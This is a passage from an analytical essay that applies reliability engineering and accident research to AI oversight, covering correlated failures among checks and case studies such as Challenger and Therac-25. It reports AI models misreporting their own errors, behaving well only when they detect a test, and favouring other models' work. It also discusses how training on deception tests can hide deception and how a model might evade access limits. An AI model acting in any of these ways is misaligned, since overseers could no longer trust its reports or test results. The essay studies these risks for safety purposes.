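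Engineers can estimate β for pumps and disks from records of how similar equipment has failed. Nobody has records like that for the checks on a powerful AI, so any value of β for an AI project is largely a guess.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Unlike disks, which wear out, software fails because somebody made a mistake. In the 1970s computer scientists therefore proposed having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and accepting the majority's answer. They called this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. They hoped that different people would make different mistakes, so that two versions would rarely fail on the same input and the others would outvote one that was wrong. Some advocates thought each version could then be less reliable, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

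In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions would fail independently. They doubted it because people tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. They noted that even mechanical failures are not always independent, since an aircraft had recently crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

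Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification, which had been cleared of ambiguities in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

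The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But they failed together far more often than chance would explain. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail on about 126 inputs, given how often each one failed. Two or more actually failed on 1,255. Three or more would be expected to fail on less than one input, but they did so on 704. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

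Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One of the other faults was a typing slip, where a programmer wrote y[i] instead of y[j]. The shared faults were usually subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch random slips more easily than common misunderstandings. If so, the faults left after testing are the ones different people are most likely to share.

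The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Programs from the two universities, nearly 5,000 kilometres apart, also shared faults, so keeping programmers apart evidently did not make them think differently.

### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had helped develop N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for several years. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a "casual programming process" rather than N-version programming, which required strict rules for isolating the teams, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also considered the programming problem too small. UCLA's own experiment had used six versions and a 64-page specification, and its researchers found only one identical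 pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments for which UCLA had published failure rates. The students had also tested the programs themselves before the 200 acceptance tests. Programs of a few hundred lines and programs of 1,300 lines were both tiny by industry standards. UCLA's specification was long partly because it told programmers which algorithms to use, and using the same algorithms made their programs more alike.

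Knight and Leveson's most important answer was that counting identical faults does not test independence. Different faults can make several programs fail on the same input, and the vote then goes wrong. Many of the faults behind the shared failures in their experiment seemed unrelated, and some were in different parts of the programs. This puzzled them until they realised that certain inputs were difficult for many programs in different ways. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) develops this explanation. UCLA had not published a test of whether its programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 new programs and also found that they did not fail independently.

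Knight and Leveson had the stronger case, but they concluded only that independence did not hold for this particular problem, not that extra versions were useless. A single program failed on an average of 700 inputs in a million, while a vote among three failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one, so someone who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of nearly 40.

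One of the critics' objections matters more for AI than for missiles. They pointed out that when most versions fail but give different answers, the system gives no answer rather than a wrong one. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure, which is true if a missile is on its way. But Swedish railways used two programs to control signals and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed, and an AI company can similarly delay a release if a single reviewer objects. At most eight of the 27 programs failed on the same test, so a system that ran them all and stopped at any disagreement would have caught every failure. It would also have stopped about 16,500 times in a million tests, and a company with a competitor close behind might not tolerate that many stops.

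Better experiments cannot fully settle how much protection several checks give in the most dangerous systems. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli extend their doubts about testing a single program to the use of several versions. They argue that no experiment can justify assuming the versions fail independently at the extreme levels of reliability these systems need.

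### Hidden and evident failures

Checks can also all be broken at once without a common cause if nobody notices when each one breaks. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay by someone who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but may not discover that the spare is also flat until they need it.

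In an oil refinery, a large leak or a pump shutdown is usually obvious, but a rarely used valve can get stuck open without causing any trouble until somebody urgently needs to close it. If that valve is meant to cut off fuel to a malfunctioning furnace, its failure turns an expensive shutdown into a deadly fire. Emergency equipment is especially prone to hidden failures because it sits idle most of the time.

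The usual remedy is to test the equipment regularly. Suppose the valve gets stuck about once every ten years. If workers test it once a year, a stuck valve will have been stuck for about six months on average when they find it, so the valve is out of action about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%. If nobody tests it for a decade, it will be out of action for more than a third of that time on average. Without tests, five valves could get stuck in different years for unrelated reasons, and all of them could still be stuck when a fire starts.

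The same can happen to an AI company's shutdown procedure or to an alarm that has never gone off. The company can find this out by running drills and planting faults. The MIRI essay's author worries more about failures in the AI itself. Some tests give a model a chance to deceive its developers. If the model takes it, the failure is evident and the developers learn something. But if they then train the model to pass those tests, they may be training it to deceive them more skilfully, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. The author finds this terrifying and considers human extinction from AI extremely likely, but the argument does not depend on that estimate. Developers who use a test to train a model can no longer be sure what a good result on the test means.

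### AI models that check other AI models

AI companies increasingly use models as reviewers. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with N-version programming again because models can now write programs so cheaply. Its main drawback used to be that N versions cost about N times as much as one. But one model may repeat a misunderstanding in every version it writes, and a similar model reviewing the code may share it, just as Knight and Leveson's students shared misunderstandings.

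There is good evidence that different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they had both answered wrongly. Models agreed more if they were accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is a problem because people are likely to rely on AI reviewers most when the models are too capable for people to check themselves.

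Buying models from different companies may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together perfectly. For human forecasters the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

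n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. These figures may not apply to today's code reviewers, because forecasting is different from looking for faults and GPT-4o is now an old model. But they do show that checks by models from three different companies are not necessarily independent.

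Models can also be biased towards their own work. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater ability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. A model may also fail to notice its own mistakes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities, when the fault was in its own set-up. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra might have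 noticed this mistake, but it would be a poor choice to check for it.

The best argument for using AI reviewers anyway is that they may be much better than people. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, had Claude review academic papers that well-paid experts had already reviewed. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, former journal editors preferred the AI's review in 87% of the pairs they judged, and another company's AI chose it in all of them. The editors' figure is impressive on its own. The gap between the two figures might be chance, but we would also expect it if models tend to favor other models' work.

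Better reviewers can give worse protection if they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose five human reviewers each miss one dangerous fault in ten, independently, so that all five miss one in 100,000. A company replaces them with five AI reviewers that each miss only one in 100, but half of each AI's misses are faults that all five miss. The AI team then misses about one fault in 200, which is 500 times as many as the human team missed. Real human reviewers share blind spots too, so the true difference would be smaller. One AI and one person who failed independently would together miss one fault in 1,000, fewer than the five AIs miss.

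A different kind of check can be more useful than another reader. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on a study in which 936 AI agents did research for 12 weeks and criticised one another's work. The criticism was not enough to make the research rigorous. Running the code and checking the data caught flaws, including errors in the code, that reviewers had missed when they read only the text of a paper. Running code can expose an error even when the reviewer thinks like the author.

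### A model that recognises a test

Safety testers usually assume that a model will behave in a test much as it will in use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, every test of its behaviour can fail for the same reason. Unlike the flooded room or the careless mechanic, this common cause is inside the model being tested.

Models have become better at noticing tests. In its November 2026 safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. A model that recognises a test may behave just as well outside it, but a good result is then weaker evidence that it will, and repeating the test many times does not fix this.

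Suppose four of the company's five checks are tests of behaviour, and the fifth is a strict limit on what the system can reach. As before, each fails one time in ten. If there is a 1% chance that the model behaves well only in tests, the probability that a dangerous fault gets past all five is:

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.001

The chance that all five checks fail is about 0.1%, compared with about 1% if the same cause could defeat all five. Another hundred tests of behaviour would leave it at about 0.1%, but a second independent check that did not rely on the model's behaviour in tests would reduce it to about 0.01%. The calculation assumes that the model cannot get round the limit on its access. People who fear a single bug expect a sufficiently capable AI to get round that limit as well as the other checks, so one fault in its goals could make all five fail.

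## Whether organisations can prevent accidents in complex systems

The arithmetic of layered checks takes each check's failure rate as given, but that rate depends on the organisation, because people have to build the checks, keep them working and act on what they find. After decades of studying accidents in nuclear plants, spacecraft and weapons, researchers still disagree about whether a good organisation can prevent them. If it can, an AI catastrophe would need a badly run project; otherwise, a few ordinary mistakes might cause one even in a competent project.

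### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopaedia article on the theory, he attributes this to two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step has to follow the last without delay, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can contain it. He calls a system without the first property linear and one without the second loosely coupled.

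| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loosely coupled | Assembly line | University |

Perrow expects "normal accidents" only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He calls them normal because they come from the nature of the system, though he thinks they are rare. A dam is tightly coupled, so nobody can stop the water once it breaks, but it is simple enough for engineers to understand why it broke. A university is complex because it is full of unplanned interactions, but it is loosely coupled. If a teacher falls ill, somebody else can take the class.

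In a normal accident, several small failures combine in a way that nobody anticipated. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 41 billion possible groups of four. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but analysts can't check them all to find the harmful ones, and a fault tree includes only the combinations that somebody thought of.

Perrow distinguishes normal accidents from the much more common kind, in which one part fails and people could have prevented the harm. In the purest normal accident, no designer, manager or operator did anything seriously wrong. An AI catastrophe of this kind would fit neither side of the argument. A bug could be one of the small failures behind it, but would not be enough alone, and the other failures could occur in a project that was working well.

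Perrow also thinks that catastrophes are much rarer than accidents. A leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 4,000 people in 1984. The US government later counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but each lacked some other condition, such as a large population nearby or wind blowing towards it. An AI able to plan might not depend on luck, because it could wait for the right conditions or create them.

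### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from an accident on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes how it unfolded. The trouble probably started when a faulty valve let water into the wrong part of the plant. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel showed this valve as closed, because the indicator registered only whether the valve had received a signal to close. Somebody had also left two other valves shut after a routine test.

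Pressure was falling in the reactor's core but rising in the tank that regulated it, and no gauge measured the water level in the core. The operators feared the tank would fill completely, which can damage the plant. They cut back the emergency pumps, as they had been trained to do, which deprived the core of water it needed. So many alarms were going off that they had to silence some of them. More than half of the core melted, and the plant came close to a disastrous release of radioactivity.

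Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before and one of which was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the four formed a minimal cut set (a combination of failures that causes an accident only if all of them occur) that nobody had identified.

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that it was not, and attributes the accident to management failures, especially in how information moves through an organisation. The best evidence for this reading is in Perrow's own account. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency pumps. They were lucky, because the reactor was running at only about 9% of its capacity. An engineer from Babcock and Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor,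 investigated and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with this equipment.

The memo then went from office to office for months. When a colleague asked the manager responsible for it about it at the water cooler, the manager said something like "no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, and the colleague wondered which problem he meant. The company sent out the warning only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

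Perrow replies that the memo stands out only in hindsight. Power companies sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and experts at Babcock and Wilcox disagreed in good faith about whether leaving the pumps on was more dangerous than turning them off. The new instructions the company sent after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months.

This is a good defence of the engineers, who had to choose between two dangers, but a weaker one of the plant. Perrow reports that three backup pumps had been out of service for two weeks, in violation of federal rules. He later wrote that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, though he thought one would have happened eventually even if they had. He may be right, but we can't conclude that from this accident, because the plant was carelessly run.

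Hopkins adds that Perrow's theory seems to fit relatively few accidents. Perrow himself excludes several of the most famous, including Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, because he thinks designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. On this evidence, most disasters have needed an organisation to fail badly. Normal accidents are still possible, and may be more likely with a technology as complex as AI, but there are few clear examples.

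### Organisations with very few accidents

Partly in response to Perrow, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that ran dangerous technology for long periods with hardly any serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises the five traits that the researchers identified on aircraft carriers and in nuclear plants and power grids:

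- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff report every mistake, study near misses, and take a long quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** People with different training propose different explanations of an event and challenge one another's.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always knows what the system is doing and checks whether its inputs explain its behaviour.
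- **Commitment to resilience.** Teams practise dealing with surprises, including by improvising.
- **Flexible authority.** Decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

If these traits explain the good records, an organisation that maintains them can run a complex system safely, and a catastrophe would happen only if it let them lapse. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the traits explain this much. The researchers who identified the traits chose organisations that were already safe and then looked at what they did. Organisations with bad records might have done many of the same things.

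The organisations also had advantages that others lack. La Porte and a colleague wrote that the organisations' staff knew almost everything technical about what they were doing. American air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, and aircraft carriers had undergone only a few major changes in nearly 75. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences.

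AI companies have almost none of these advantages. They change their technology constantly, they compete with one another, and they can't explain much of what their models do. The research is good evidence that people can make a familiar technology very safe, but weak evidence that they can do the same with a new one. Some of the traits may still help, since practising for surprises is most useful to people who expect many of them.

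### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the American military's control of nuclear weapons because the optimists' view, that good organisation can prevent accidents, should hold there if it holds anywhere. Everyone involved wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and the armed forces had money, discipline and constant training.

In a chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan describes several incidents from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. At a base in California, the air force put nuclear warheads on nine test missiles, then launched a tenth in a test planned before the crisis. Nobody had considered that the Soviet Union might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack. Officers in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without authorisation, and somebody later altered the evidence to hide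 this from senior commanders.

On 28 October 1962 the air defence command heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a tape that simulated an attack, and officers in the control room thought the attack was real. They discovered the mistake only when there was no explosion in Tampa. One person's error had caused a false alarm, and the people who should have caught it missed it, although nobody launched a missile in response.

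A safety measure could also create a new danger. The air force had a radar station at Thule, in Greenland, to warn of a Soviet attack. It kept a bomber circling overhead so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could see whether the base was still there. But the bomber carried nuclear weapons. If one had exploded in a crash, it would have looked like confirmation that an attack had begun.

In *Limits of safety* (1995), Sagan gives three reasons why organisations that run complex systems cannot be completely safe. Extra safety devices often introduce hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling lets problems spread quickly, and people learn too little from accidents because they are protecting their own interests. Leaders would rather blame an operator than admit that a procedure is dangerous, so operators avoid reporting incidents. Sagan found that the military did not change its procedures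 after the incidents of 1962 and repeated many of the same dangerous operations during an alert in 1973.

In *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Milan reproduces the closing pages of Sagan's 1993 book on the subject, where Sagan calls the problems "not the product of incompetent organizations". Sagan thought the military had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected.

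Leveson and colleagues point out that people can read the near misses as proof of luck or as proof that the defences held. When they wrote, no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident in more than 60 years. Sagan's evidence is strongest on a narrower point, that serious failures can happen in a disciplined organisation without its leaders finding out. It doesn't show how close any of those failures came to causing a war. The absence of a nuclear war is not very reassuring either, because nobody would be left to observe one that had killed everybody.

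### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson and her colleagues argue that both Perrow and his critics pay too much attention to parts that fail. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, crashed even though its legs, software and engines all met their specifications. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during its descent, their sensors sent a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. The programmers had understood this signal to mean that the craft had landed, so their software shut down the engines.

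A backup computer running the same program would have shut down the engines too. More reliable parts would not have helped either, because reliability measures how well a part meets its specification, and a specification can be dangerous. Leveson and colleagues mention that reactors of the Chernobyl design had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

They therefore treat safety as a problem of control. Regulators set limits for companies, managers for engineers, and operators or software for machines. Each needs accurate information about whatever it controls. An accident happens when a necessary limit is missing, when nobody enforces it, or when a controller is wrong about the state of what it controls. For example, the operators at Three Mile Island thought the core had enough water, and the lander's software registered a landing that had not happened.

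This account also gives designers more responsibility than Perrow's does. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet both have had very few accidents for systems of that type, while mining, which he classed differently, has always been dangerous. He admitted that he might have judged some systems partly by how often they had accidents. Leveson and colleagues argue against classifying whole industries this way, because engineers can choose how complex and tightly coupled to make each system.

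On this view, a catastrophe can happen without a broken part or a bug in the usual sense, but only if there is a gap in control that some person or organisation could have closed. This is closer to the claim that a whole project would have to fail. However, investigators can find such a gap after almost any accident. Finding it beforehand is harder, particularly when the system is an AI that its makers only partly understand.

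### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to keep hot gas inside one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA that the seals might not work in freezing weather. A presidential commission criticised NASA's decision-making, and many concluded that managers under pressure to keep to schedule had broken the rules and knowingly risked the astronauts' lives.

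The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a more worrying conclusion in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She found that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Engineers had known about damage to the O-rings for years. After each flight they worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it, for example by adding heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk.

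Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she attributes the Challenger launch to an "institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger". Knowledge was also scattered among separate groups, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005). *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradual reversal in the burden of proof. NASA once expected engineers to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 those who wanted to delay one had to show that it was unsafe. The Thiokol engineers did not have enough cold-weather data to show this.

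Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth. Suppose each flight had a one in 25 chance of disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row would then be:

(24/25)^24 ≈ 0.38

A record like NASA's would therefore be quite likely even if the shuttle were far too dangerous to fly. The successful flights were evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than they must have seemed to people who had watched every flight return.

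The checks on this launch included inspections, formal reviews and a direct warning from the people who knew the seals best. The launch could go ahead without anyone skipping a check because the people carrying them out shared a belief about how much damage was acceptable, and that belief was a common cause of failure. The boosters also had a second O-ring behind the first. Leveson and colleagues report that this backup made managers more willing to launch in the cold, and that it also failed.

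Each side of the AI debate can find support in the shuttle accident. After launch, a flaw in one joint was enough to destroy the shuttle. But the flaw reached the launch pad because a large organisation had known about it and, over several years, come to accept it. Perrow would call that a plain mistake, and in hindsight it was. Vaughan argues that it did not look like one from inside the organisation, so a manager or inspector who asked whether everyone had followed the rules would have found little to object to.

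The pattern returned in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. Foam had struck its wing during the launch, as foam had struck shuttles many times before, and managers had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. Vaughan worked for the board that investigated the accident, and her chapter of its report compares the two histories. NASA had studied its earlier disaster thoroughly but still came to accept a different flaw as normal.

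### Applying the theories to AI

Vaughan (2006) argues in *NASA Revisited* that the theory spread from sociology to policy makers through analogy after the Columbia accident. Others have since used analogies to apply these theories to AI, at first to fairly ordinary systems.

Dietterich argued that people should deploy AI in high-risk settings only if the organisation around it can be highly reliable. Face recognition software used by police at 15 public events in South Wales led them to 234 people with outstanding warrants but also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. The danger depends on the organisation as much as on the error rate, because an office with time to check each alarm might cope, while a single officer facing someone who may be armed could not.

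Dietterich also proposed that AI systems watch their human colleagues for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations. That might help in a hospital or control room, but it would do less to protect people from a fault in the AI itself, since the fault could affect the AI's judgement of when to stop.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, expected normal accidents to increase as AI made systems more complex and harder to understand. They proposed rating a system before an accident happens. Analysts estimate how quickly the AI's output takes effect and how often a person checks it. They also score how easily people can observe and correct the system, and how complex and tightly coupled it is. To set an upper limit on the damage, analysts imagine that a malicious person has taken control of the AI. The scores depend heavily on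 judgement, and Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that separating the AI from its surroundings takes some intuition.

They also describe other researchers' attempt to reconcile Perrow with his critics. An organisation may be highly reliable at first, then drift away from its procedures as staff find quicker ways to work. This does no harm until an emergency requires everyone to act together, which they no longer know how to do. Perrow may be right that an accident is inevitable, but that matters little if the system will probably be retired first. For example, a plant with a one in 1,000 chance of disaster each year has only about a 3% chance of a disaster over 30 years. This is less comforting for AI, because people may keep building more powerful systems indefinitely.

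Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's theory to the companies building the most capable models. They argue that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, and they identify four mechanisms:

- **Production pressure.** Competition makes safety work look like a delay, until the people who want to wait have to prove their case.
- **False assurance from past success.** Each model that a company releases without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, even if that one is much more capable.
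- **Structural secrecy.** Information fails to reach the people who could act on it, because safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately. Nobody has to hide anything.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Outside inspectors come to depend on the company they inspect. AI companies largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

They illustrate the first two mechanisms with Challenger, the third with Three Mile Island and the fourth with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manufacturer did much of the safety certification itself. The second mechanism is a particular problem for the view that organisations will learn to trust AI gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust AI with more important tasks after it has built a good record on less important ones, and NASA came to trust its O-rings through similar experience.

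The argument has serious limits, most of which Barkett and colleagues state themselves. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators did so because all three ended in disaster. The cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. If 1,000 organisations had all four mechanisms and only three had a disaster, a study of those three would look the same as this one. Perrow similarly complained that accident investigators blame the conditions they find at a wrecked plant and never visit the plants where the same conditions did no harm.

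Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil to healthcare. AI companies probably have the problem too. But most organisations in those industries never have a catastrophe, so the presence of the problem is less useful for predicting one.

The evidence from AI companies is also ambiguous. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their safety policies, but both could also happen at organisations that were learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest using the timing of policy changes to distinguish learning from drift. A company that is learning should change its policies after new safety findings, while one that is drifting should loosen them after a competitor's release. They have not yet run this test. They accept that AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA did, but doubt that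 awareness is enough.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Perrow mainly recommends changing the system instead of the people. He would abandon or shrink the systems that could kill the most people, or redesign them with more slack. Air traffic control is the best evidence that redesign can work. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct most mistakes before anyone is hurt, and each handles a separate section of the sky. Companies resist adding slack because it reduces efficiency. An AI developer could add similar slack by delaying the effects of a model's decisions and limiting what each copy can access.

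Leveson and colleagues also prefer removing a hazard to adding another check, and they offer some evidence that early attention to safety saves both time and money. The evidence comes from a computer simulation of a new NASA programme. In the simulation, pressing engineers to work faster made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because they had to redo so much work. Leveson and colleagues report that managers were surprised by the analysis but found it very convincing.

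SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme to keep submarines from flooding, has the most impressive record. In 45 years, the Navy had not lost a submarine in the programme because its hull gave way. SUBSAFE gives safety complete priority, but only for this one hazard, and preventing flooding also keeps the submarine able to do its job. The Navy also doesn't have to compete on price. Leveson and colleagues doubt that other organisations could simply copy the programme. An AI company might come closest by choosing one narrow danger, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and refusing to compromise on preventing it.

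Many of these writers want more people to have the power to stop work. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this is safe because the sailor can only choose the safer option, and the sky around a carrier is usually empty. At busy airports, pilots who abandoned a landing have nearly hit aircraft taking off from another runway. Letting any employee delay a model's release would be like letting any sailor call off a carrier landing, but letting anyone switch off a model that already runs a power grid might be dangerous in the way that abandoning a landing at a busy airport is.

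Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report to someone outside the chain of managers responsible for the launch, and want managers to answer objections in writing. They would also apply the burden of proof NASA once used, so that a company must show that each new model is safe before releasing it more widely. *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that a well-known handbook by two high-reliability researchers does not emphasise a powerful safety executive independent of production, though other work on the subject does.

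Sagan's history offers some evidence that outsiders can help. In the 1950s the air force planned to send its bombers to overseas bases where a surprise attack could have destroyed them. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation pointed this out, but officers resisted until the analysts went around them to senior air force leaders. Adding more people of the same kind is less certain to help. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, reports some evidence that increased security at nuclear plants had unwanted effects on the guards, but argues that this is a reason to plan carefully, not proof that extra guards bring no benefit.

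Barkett and colleagues recommend copying two institutions from American aviation to learn from mistakes. An independent board investigates crashes and publishes all its findings, and a separate system lets people report problems anonymously and without punishment. The reporting system is necessary because people may keep quiet to avoid blame, as Sagan's operators did. It may also be the more important of the two for AI, since anonymous reports can reveal a dangerous habit before the first disaster, while crash investigations start only after one.

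## What investigations of software disasters found

Investigators have studied a few software disasters closely enough to test both sides of the argument. For each one, we can ask what the fault was, which checks should have caught it, and whether a well-run project with the same fault would have had the same accident. The last question is hypothetical, so nobody can answer it with certainty. It seems fair to expect a well-run project to take the precautions engineers already knew about, but not to foresee everything the investigators later found.

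### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had only 11, but between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave massive overdoses to six people, several of whom died.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. The great danger was that the strong beam would fire with no target in its path. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two coding errors that could cause this. In Tyler, Texas, an operator typed X for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to E for electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software moved the target away but kept the strong beam. In Yakima, Washington, the software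 used a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, and it skipped a safety check whenever the counter was zero. An operator who pressed a button at that moment could start the strong beam without the target.

A second programmer might have found either error, but the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had one person write the software and did little testing of its separate parts. AECL drew a fault tree in 1983 but left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and did not explain the figure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a switch, modified the machines and told users that they were at least 100,000 times safer. The machine in Yakima already had this modification when it overdosed a woman that December.

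An older model, the Therac-20, provides the best evidence on whether the fault was enough by itself. Its software contained the error that killed two patients in Tyler, but separate electrical circuits prevented the beam from starting in a dangerous position. At a teaching hospital in Chicago, students who typed in unusual ways sometimes blew the machine's fuses, but nobody was hurt. AECL had left these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead, so in that machine the bug alone could kill a patient.

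Not all engineers have learned from this. In *The Therac-25*, a look back 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warns that software now often controls the hardware backups too. A fuse does not depend on the program that went wrong, but a software-controlled backup may contain a related mistake.

The Therac-25, a famous example of what a bug can do, is an unusual case. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents have come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation nobody thought to include, and not from coding errors.

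### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that it also wounded 97 people. A Patriot battery meant to shoot down such missiles never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, explains why.

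The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. It therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every tick. To predict where a Scud would appear next, it used the missile's speed and the time, so the error in distance was roughly:

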